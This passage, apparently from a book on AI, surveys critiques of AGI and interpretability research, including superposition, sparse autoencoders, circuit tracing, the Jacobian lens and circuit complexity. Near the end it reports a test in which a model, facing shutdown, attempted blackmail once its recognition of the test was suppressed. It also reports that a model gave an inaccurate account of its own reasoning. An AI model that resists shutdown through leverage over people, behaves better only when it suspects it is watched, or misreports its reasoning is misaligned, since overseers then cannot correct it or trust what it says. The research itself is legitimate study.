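Some critics accept that a physical system can be intelligent but deny that today's artificial networks are the right kind. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) examines three families of modern AI and concludes that deep networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. Sublime argues that the real threat comes from the limits and uses of current systems and from the lack of regulation. The results of 2026 weaken the forecast about AGI, since larger networks and new training methods have overcome limitations that looked fundamental a few years earlier. The warning about current systems still stands because it does not depend on whether AGI arrives.

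Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, makes the stronger claim that current kinds of neural network cannot become generally intelligent at any size. Bui calls them static function approximators and compares them to a "sophisticated sponge" because they soak up patterns but cannot reorganise their own structure, an ability Bui thinks genuine understanding requires. In Bui's view, the proofs that a large enough network can approximate any function do not answer this objection, because they address the wrong level of abstraction.

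Although a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, its behavior can still change, because it can write notes and act on them later. Similarly, the 6502 chip ran three different games on the same wiring because its memory held different programs. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra used notes to learn the rules of unfamiliar games, without any change to its weights. Bui could reply that GPT-6 Astra still did not understand the games. But if no performance could count as understanding, the claim no longer predicts what networks will be unable to do.

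The most specific criticism comes from Yann LeCun, who defended neural networks against the charge of alchemy in 2017. His main complaint about large language models, in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is that they learn by predicting every detail of their input. This works for text, because a model can assign a probability to each of some 50,000 possible tokens, but it doesn't work for video. Even a picture of 100 by 100 grey dots, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with over 24,000 digits. Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable anyway. Scientists predict the pressure of a gas by ignoring the positions of its molecules, and LeCun thinks an intelligent machine must learn to ignore details in the same way.

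He also says that a pure language model cannot plan, because it has no model of the world in which to try out actions before choosing one. It produces one token after another and does not search for the best answer. Some systems generate many answers and pick the one that another network rates highest, but he considers this a very primitive form of search. Finally, he says that developers improve models by having experts answer questions, but there will always be unusual questions that nobody covered, and a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid when asked one of them.

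LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is also made of neural networks, so none of this is an argument against them. One network turns the input into a more abstract description, and another predicts how that description will change. The builder has to prevent the first network from giving every input the same description, which would be easy to predict but useless. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he expects this to take several conceptual breakthroughs. He leads AMI Labs, a company pursuing advanced machine intelligence, so he has an interest in the outcome.

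Later results count against part of LeCun's argument. Astra had to explore and plan in games it had never seen, and it solved mathematical problems that experts had designed to be difficult. Its makers also used reinforcement learning, so it is not a *pure* language model in LeCun's sense, and he can argue that they had to go beyond the method he criticised. His point about the physical world still largely holds, because turn-based games with fixed rules do not test whether a system can predict what will happen when a child runs across a wet floor.

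LeCun also objects to the phrase "general intelligence", since a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. Evolution gave people the abilities they needed to survive, not an ability to do everything. This limits what we can infer from the brain's example, but it is no obstacle to AGI if AGI means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot succeed

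According to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, one can prove that learning from data will not produce human-like intelligence in any feasible amount of time. Their proof imagines an engineer who can collect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer needs a learning method that finds a reasonably short program A for responding to new situations. It does not have to be good, only better than chance:

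Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of those that would be suitably human in that situation. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would do, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat this by a small margin ε. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a different problem. Someone supplies pairs, each a string of binary digits and one further digit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program always predicts the further digit correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Earlier work had shown that this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows too fast for any practical method.
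2. Suppose the engineer had an efficient learning method. Run it on these pairs and test the resulting program on new ones.
3. If the program beats the coin, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, there is none. The engineer would then have an efficient solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method can exist.

The linguistics site Neerlandistiek (2024) summarised the theorem with the qualification that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof fails because it leaves out such assumptions. He points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the second step requires a method that can learn almost any pattern a computer can efficiently generate, while an engineer needs one that can learn human behaviour, which has a lot of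 structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, and a method that learns to predict them need not be able to break a code.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by substituting other tasks for human behaviour. The same proof would imply that no method can learn to classify ImageNet photographs, which networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The theorem shows only that every learning method fails on some patterns, which theorists already knew, and does not establish that human behaviour is one of them.

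Anyone who wants to repair the proof must describe human behaviour mathematically and show that the description is hard to learn, even for networks whose design suits the task, as convolution suits images. Finding a few kinds of behaviour that nobody could learn to predict is not enough. For example, a person can encrypt messages with a secret random key, but a machine that could not guess the results could still be intelligent. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning *can* produce AGI, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

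Language models provide some practical evidence for Guerzhoy's side. The largest model in Kaplan's study gave the right token, on average, thousands of times the probability it would have in a random choice from 50,000 tokens. No single success can refute a theorem about how effort grows as situations get longer, but human text clearly has more pattern than the hard cases in the proof.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also call AGI mathematically impossible, for a different reason. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that a machine would have to cope with an open-ended world in which past data are a poor guide to the future. They do not accept high benchmark scores as counterevidence, because models may have seen the questions in training, the tests may contain mistakes, and developers may aim for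 the score itself. FrontierMath did contain many errors. ARC Prize, however, tested Astra on unpublished games, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain that result. Their main argument also faces the objection that people act intelligently without a complete model of the world or of one another. The lack of such a model therefore cannot by itself rule out an intelligent machine.

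## Attempts to read what trained networks compute, 2020–2026

A trained network is a finite list of numbers that researchers can copy, record and alter as often as they like, whereas human behaviour may be too open-ended for anyone to model completely. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hinton, Berkeley and others used this advantage to find out what a few hidden units did. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do the same for modern networks, using their weights and activity to work out what they compute.

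Chris Olah and his colleagues set out the main ideas of this research in 2020, after studying image classifiers. They proposed looking for features, patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable. Weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that each carry out an identifiable step. For example, detectors of edges and curves in the early layers feed detectors of car wheels and dogs' heads in later ones. But many individual units responded to several unrelated things, so nobody could label them sensibly.

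### More features than units

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, probably causes these muddled units. Each feature then has its own direction (a fixed pattern of activity across many units), and each unit contributes to many features.

Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three features. The first feature sets the units to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these patterns point away from each other at equal angles. To read how strongly a feature is present, a later unit multiplies the layer's activity by the feature's own two numbers, adds the products and treats a negative total as zero:

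| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for first | Reading for second | Reading for third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are active and cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if most features are inactive most of the time. That is plausible for concepts in text, since few sentences mention both Dallas and photosynthesis, for example.

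Larger layers have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. A layer with d units has at least e^(dε²/4) directions such that the cosine of the angle between any two lies between −ε and ε. The cosine between two features' directions measures how much one feature, when active, disturbs the reading of the other. For 10,000 units and ε = 0.1, the formula gives e²⁵, or about 72 billion directions.

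Minsky had complained that a distributed network represents no idea separately, because each weight serves many pieces of knowledge. If features are directions, he was right about the weights and units, but the network may still represent ideas separately, as directions that researchers have to find.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that searches for these directions. It takes the activity x of one layer and describes it as a mixture of entries from a long list, called a dictionary, which training builds up:

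f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f lists the strength of every entry, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one entry, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training lowers this loss:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active entries, and λ sets how much it counts. The builder keeps the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long columns.

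The three-feature example shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary with four entries, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), could reconstruct every pattern in the table, but it would need two entries, with a total strength of 1.37, for each of the second and third features. A dictionary of the three true directions needs a total strength of 1 for each feature. If the features occur equally often and one at a time, the penalty averages 1.24λ for the four entries and λ for the true directions, so training favours the true directions.

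The same penalty can also distort the results. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for a feature whose true strength is 1 is only 0.9. If two features at right angles always occur together, the penalty is 2λ for listing them separately but 1.41λ for a single merged entry. The autoencoder will merge them even if the network uses them separately, so a low loss does not guarantee that the dictionary matches the network's features.

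After training, researchers label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 Anthropic found an entry in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When researchers held this entry at a very high value, the model produced text saying it was the bridge.

### Testing whether a feature does anything

The bridge experiment is an intervention, a deliberate change to a network's activity. Researchers need interventions because a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it. In the chip Jonas and Kording studied, some transistors responded strongly to a pixel's brightness although they had no direct connection with it.

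Researchers can remove a feature (ablation), strengthen it (steering), or replace it with one recorded on a different input (patching). If the output changes, the feature matters, but this alone may reveal as little as removing transistors from the chip did. An intervention is more informative when it produces a specific change the researcher predicted. For example, if a model answers "Austin" to a question about Dallas by first activating a feature for Texas, then replacing that feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". This change would be unlikely if the features' labels were plausible but wrong.

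### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete account of a trained network so far is of one that does addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number had a separate input, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4.

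The researchers found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then computes the answer as follows:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which give two positions on a circle.
2. It multiplies these values and combines the products, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This adds the two angles.
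3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The result is largest when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results.

With k = 1, each step of the clock is about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. These angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of 7.

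One value of k would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer eight places away scores 0.998. If all five values of k count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one eight places away scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. First, the numbers the network uses to represent its inputs form waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of k) have a noticeable size, and the network goes on to use five of them. Second, the weights that lead from the hidden units to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, with less than 0.55 per cent of the whole left over. Third, for 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short formula with a single value of k accounts for over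 85 per cent of the variation.

Fourth, they replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the hidden units' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten patterns | 5.27 |

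The network performed slightly better without the parts that the account leaves out, so those parts were mostly noise. Removing the ten patterns made it worse than a model that gives every answer the same probability, which would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The account isn't quite complete, because 79 hidden units fit a formula less well than the others, but it comes close to passing Lillicrap and Kording's test of whether a programmer could write the network without training it.

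### What the addition network reveals about training

The same network could also be used to study learning opacity. It soon got every training example right but kept failing on new pairs until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get those right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. From the outside, the network appears to learn addition all at once.

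Because they knew the procedure, Nanda and colleagues could track its development during training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output, and again with only those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circular procedure gradually formed, while the ordinary test score barely changed. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks never learned to generalise.

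In this case, the new ability appeared suddenly but had a gradual cause, which someone who knew what to measure could have tracked in advance. The researchers acknowledged that they could not predict when the ability would appear. They had to finish reading the trained network before they knew what to measure during training.

Their success did not lead to a method that works on every network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to the operations of other mathematical groups. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings could produce a quite different mechanism even for modular addition. By contrast, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometry in a very different kind of network, one that generates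 images of the answers.

Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a far less readable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had been using the wrong mathematical tool. The powers of 3 modulo 7, for instance, run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. To multiply 2 by 4 modulo 7, one can add their places in this list. Counting from zero, 2 is in place 2 and 4 is in place 4. Their sum, 6, is one full round of the list and leads back to 1, which is the right answer because 8 is 1 modulo 7. When the researchers described the network's activity in terms of places in such a list, it used only a few frequencies, and they could read it as addition on a circle.

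The second description changed the researchers' understanding but not the network's weights. Multiplication was a favourable case, however, because mathematicians had known the right description for centuries. Nobody has a comparable list of places for the knowledge a language model uses to answer a question about divorce.

### Tracing steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied similar ideas to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was selling to the public. They compare the work to biology, because training resembles evolution in being simple while its products are intricate. Their method, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* introduces, has five main steps:

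1. Train a replacement model that imitates most of the original's hidden units with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. For a particular prompt, add correction terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce, and copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers others, and discard the minor influences.
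4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Change those features in the original model and see whether the predicted effects follow.

One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model was therefore using an intermediate step, not only recalling a memorised answer, although a direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

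Another experiment tested whether the model, which writes one token at a time, prepares for a rhyme in advance. The poem's first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line in "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. In 25 other poems the researchers inserted one of two words at this point, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. They found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. If choosing a rhyme ahead of time counts as planning, LeCun's complaint that a pure language model cannot plan is too strong, though Claude had received training beyond the prediction of text.

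To add 36 and 59, the model used two groups of features. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined that it ended in 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, which is a reason for caution about a model's written reasoning. The last-digit features were also active in some unexpected places, such as a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

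In these experiments, changing a feature often had the effect expected from its label, which suggests that features influence the output and do not merely accompany certain words. In one experiment, however, the researchers had to raise features to six times their usual strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. A change that large may push the model into a state that it never enters by itself. Some connections also ran through the attention patterns, which the method copies but does not explain. The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original by different steps. The researchers accept this and treat the diagrams as hypotheses to test on the original model.

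Another limitation is that Lindsey and colleagues mostly published their successes. They estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they write that even in those cases they had described only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Google DeepMind lowers its aims

In the same month a team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda, who had deciphered the addition network, published disappointing results from a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising prompts in which a user intends harm. The team trained linear probes, which use labelled examples to learn a single weighted sum of their inputs, some on the model's ordinary activity and others on the autoencoder's features. The probes trained on ordinary activity did better, particularly on kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. The team concluded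 that its autoencoders were losing useful information or splitting it up badly, and gave research on them a lower priority.

By the end of 2025 the team had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now preferred to start from a particular safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helped.

The negative result is good evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them for discovery. A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for and has examples of. Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that a method with few built-in assumptions can find mechanisms nobody would have guessed. Their account of how the model adds 36 and 59 supports this. They, too, call their method a stepping stone and expect to replace it.

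### Training networks to be readable

Another option is to make a network simpler before trying to read it. In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI described small language models trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of a network that could do a given task.

One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A few units detected the opening mark and recorded which kind it was, and an attention head copied this information to the end of the text. This circuit was small enough to draw and explain. It did the task when the researchers switched off the rest of the network, and the network failed without it.

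Networks with so few connections needed far more computing power to reach the same loss as ordinary ones, and the researchers had difficulty making larger networks that stayed readable. The method doesn't explain the systems people already use, and no company is likely to build its most capable model this way while it takes so much more computing power. But the networks with few connections learned the same tasks in a simpler form, which shows that some of the complexity of ordinary networks comes from how people train them.

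### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a way to read a large model using fewer resources. Their Jacobian lens links directions in the model's activity to words the model might say later. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

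To build the lens, they calculated how a slight change in the activity h at one layer would affect the activity at the last layer, from which the model computes its score for each token. They averaged this effect over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying any later activity h by J, and then by the weights that produce the token scores, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over prompts picks out words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, whereas a single prompt could reveal only what the model is about to say there.

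One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it showed up in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", leaving the rest of the activity alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the swap in 54 per cent of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 per cent.

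The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" already contained a trace of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves. These swaps worked later in the network than the animal swaps, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth, so the model was using the intermediate step before it had an answer. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens likewise showed 21, then 42, then 49.

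Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that a few of these directions can describe the J-space. It accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, and typically about 25 of its directions are active at once. To find out whether this small part was special, they split the activity that represents a concept into the part inside the J-space and everything else, and swapped each separately:

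| Task | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item that the model was told to think of | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a two-step question | 61% | 28% |

The second figure for two-step questions fell from 28 to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space at a later layer. The J-space part was usually much smaller than the other part, accounting for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the first task and 10 to 15 per cent in the second.

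The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers built the lens to find directions that make the model say particular words, so these directions were bound to influence which item the model named. The second row is better evidence, because the words involved appear nowhere in the model's answer.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers. In the most severe version, the model could hardly answer two-step questions but did about as well as before on MMLU,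 a multiple-choice test.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these findings with global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. The paper notes that most of what a brain does, such as controlling breathing, never becomes available in this way. It takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

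Anthropic invited comments on the work from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to peer review than to an independent test. A Hugging Face post, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on a model with public weights. This suggests that the lens is useful beyond Claude, but it does not confirm the main figures.

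The lens can also reveal something about a model's behaviour that is not visible in its answers. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was given the role of an email assistant, and the emails revealed an executive's affair and his plan to shut the assistant down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them its written reasoning described the scenario as a test. As the model read the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model described the scenario as a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167, so recognising the test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

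The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network. In a broader experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, and the answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

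### How much of a large model anyone can explain

No single percentage answers this question, because researchers use different standards. The closest thing to an overall figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who reported satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts. But they judged this themselves, on prompts they chose, for a small model from 2024. If an explanation had to include every step, the share would be far lower, because even the successful ones left out most of the mechanism.

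A stricter test of an explanation is whether it predicts what happens when somebody changes the network. By this standard the Jacobian lens succeeded on 54 to 70 per cent of two-step questions and about 40 per cent of the broader set. These figures cover only one step in questions designed to have an obvious intermediate concept, so they don't apply to a model's behaviour in general. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the model's activity, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour researchers can explain.

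The addition network met the strictest standard, because researchers could replace most of its hidden units with written formulas and lose almost no performance. None of the studies of Claude comes close to this. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann judge that methods of explanation are still far from accounting for everything language models do.

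Labour is one obstacle. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tracing method took a few hours even for a short, simple prompt and still captured only a fraction of the computation. At three hours a prompt, someone working 2,000 hours a year could study about 670 prompts and, at the same success rate, explain about 170 of them to their own satisfaction. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that larger networks would require automated analysis, and Gurnee and colleagues have since tried the lens as part of an automated system for auditing models. Automation would not remove every difficulty, because researchers have proved that some versions of the search for circuits are intractable.

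How much of a model needs to be explained also depends on the purpose. A few well-tested examples, such as the experiments with Texas and the spider, are enough to show that language models can reason in steps. But to rule out a hidden danger, researchers need to know that the explanation leaves out nothing important. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss the relevant computation, so finding no problem would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

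## Whether networks are too complex to understand even in principle, 2022–2026

Automation could reduce the work of explaining a network, but it would not help if networks were too complex for anyone to understand. People who believe this mean different things by "complex". Some are referring to the course of training, and others to the search for an explanation of the finished network. Landgrebe and Smith conclude from complexity that nobody can build AGI.

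Yudkowsky had complained that people often use "complexity" just as a name for what they do not understand. Stein and Raidl give the word a specific meaning. They treat training as a dynamical system, a set of numbers that changes over time by a fixed rule, with the weights as its state and the training data as its environment. They argue that training, like weather and animal populations, contains feedback and is sensitive to both its starting state and its environment.

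### Small causes with large effects

Their example of sensitivity is a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

x(next) = 4x(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of its maximum. A population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996.

Developers draw a network's starting weights at random. According to Stein and Raidl, the exact values matter less than the distribution they come from. They cite 2010 experiments in which Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio changed only the range of the starting weights, which for one activation function changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues changed a single number in the distribution, and a network that had failed to learn began to learn.

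Training stalls mainly because an activation function can be almost flat for large inputs. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs of typical size 1 and random weights of typical size 0.1. Most of the products cancel, leaving a total of typical size 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. There, the common activation function tanh has a slope of only 0.007, compared with 1 at zero. Backpropagation multiplies each correction by this slope, so the weights hardly change. With weights of typical size 0.03, the total is about 0.95, the slope is 0.45, and training can proceed.

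The correction to each weight depends on the other weights, so every correction changes later ones. Stein and Raidl think this feedback may be why nobody has a usable formula for the path a realistic network's weights will take. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from the results instead. They may design experiments that favour the result they hope for, or rely on statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold, and some findings about networks have failed to replicate.

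What a network learns also depends on its training data. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then switching to more varied ones. How well it classified new shapes depended on when they switched. In another experiment, a change too small for anyone to see in one training image altered a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

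Stein and Raidl conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because a method without the properties that cause it would no longer learn as networks do. They suspect that reducing opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless systems are built to be interpretable from the start.

Their examples support a weaker conclusion. A property can be essential to a system and still be one that people understand. The population formula has an exact solution:

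x(n) = sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x(0))

Each generation doubles an angle. The two starting populations differ by about 0.01 in this angle, and after ten doublings they differ by about 10, which is more than three full cycles of sin². Anyone who knows this understands exactly why the two populations diverge, and can calculate the tenth generation without calculating the nine before it.

The arithmetic about flat activation functions also suggests a remedy. If a unit has n inputs, starting its weights at a typical size of 1/√n keeps its total input near 1, however large n is. The effect of the invisible change to the training image was predictable too, though only by calculation and not by looking at the image, and the experimenters had calculated which change would do the damage.

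Stein and Raidl make a stronger case about the present. They ask whether researchers can predict the general character of a training run without carrying it out, and researchers usually can't. But even if they never could, they might still be able to understand what the finished network does. Nanda and his colleagues could explain the addition network's procedure, although they could not have predicted when the network would learn it.

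### When running it is the only way to know

Some processes may be what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their result with much less work than going through every step. If training is irreducible, nobody can know what a network will learn without training it. If a trained network is also irreducible, nobody can predict its answers without doing about as much computation as the network does.

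This may well be true of large networks, but people can understand a system without predicting what it will do, as the designers of planning programs do. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of an AI that is superhuman in one domain and that people understand completely. Programmers wrote it by hand and can say what each part is for. Yet Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to repeat one second of its search.

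Computational irreducibility therefore rules out a quick way of predicting every answer, but it still allows an account of the method, the middle of Marr's three levels. Researchers lack such an account for large networks, and one may not exist, because language models, unlike Deep Blue, do not use a method that somebody designed.

### Searching for the right circuit

Even if a short account of a network exists, finding it could take too long. A simple construction shows why some versions of the search for circuits are intractable.

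A logic puzzle can consist of many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". It is easy to build a network with one hidden unit for each condition and an output unit that fires only if every condition holds. The smallest circuit in this network is the smallest part that gives the same output for every input when everything else is off. If the puzzle has no solution, the output never fires and the smallest circuit is empty; otherwise, the circuit contains at least one unit. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore quickly settle whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, which most computer scientists believe no method can do. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to try, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

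Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the computational complexity of circuit discovery in a 2025 paper. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites their paper but still aims at automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The two projects are compatible because intractability concerns the worst case. It means that no method is fast on every network, including networks built to encode a hard puzzle.

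Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that finding suitable weights for a neural network is intractable in the worst case, even for a network of three threshold units, if it has enough inputs. Gradient descent still works on the data people care about. Similarly, the search for circuits may be easier on the networks that training produces than in the worst case. Researchers can also settle for a circuit that is small and nearly right.

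The search can also turn up too many answers. Take the two small networks for "one or the other but not both", one with hidden units A ("at least one") and B ("both"), the other with C ("only the first") and D ("only the second"). Combine them into a single network whose output fires when A − B + C + D exceeds 0.5:

| x₁ | x₂ | A − B | C + D | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
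| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher switches off hidden units C and D, sees that the network still works, and reports that its procedure is "at least one, minus both". Another switches off A and B and reports a different procedure. Each remaining circuit has two hidden units, and no smaller circuit would work. A third researcher might remove each pair in turn, find that nothing changes, and conclude that neither pair matters.

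*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same problem in language models. Researchers can arrive at different circuit descriptions of the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. The paper calls this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. It also says that researchers often assume each part of a network does only one job. According to the paper, methods that scale to large models tend to look for a procedure somebody has already specified, so they are likely to miss an unexpected one. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have this kind of redundancy, since it reached "Austin" both through Texas and directly from Dallas.

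The conflict in the small network disappears if researchers ask what the network computes instead of which part is sufficient. Either pair is sufficient, but the only correct account of the computation includes both. Removing both pairs at once would show this, because the network would then fail. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 units contains about 500,000 pairs and about 3 × 10²³ groups of ten, so researchers need some idea of where to look.

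### Complexity as an argument against AGI

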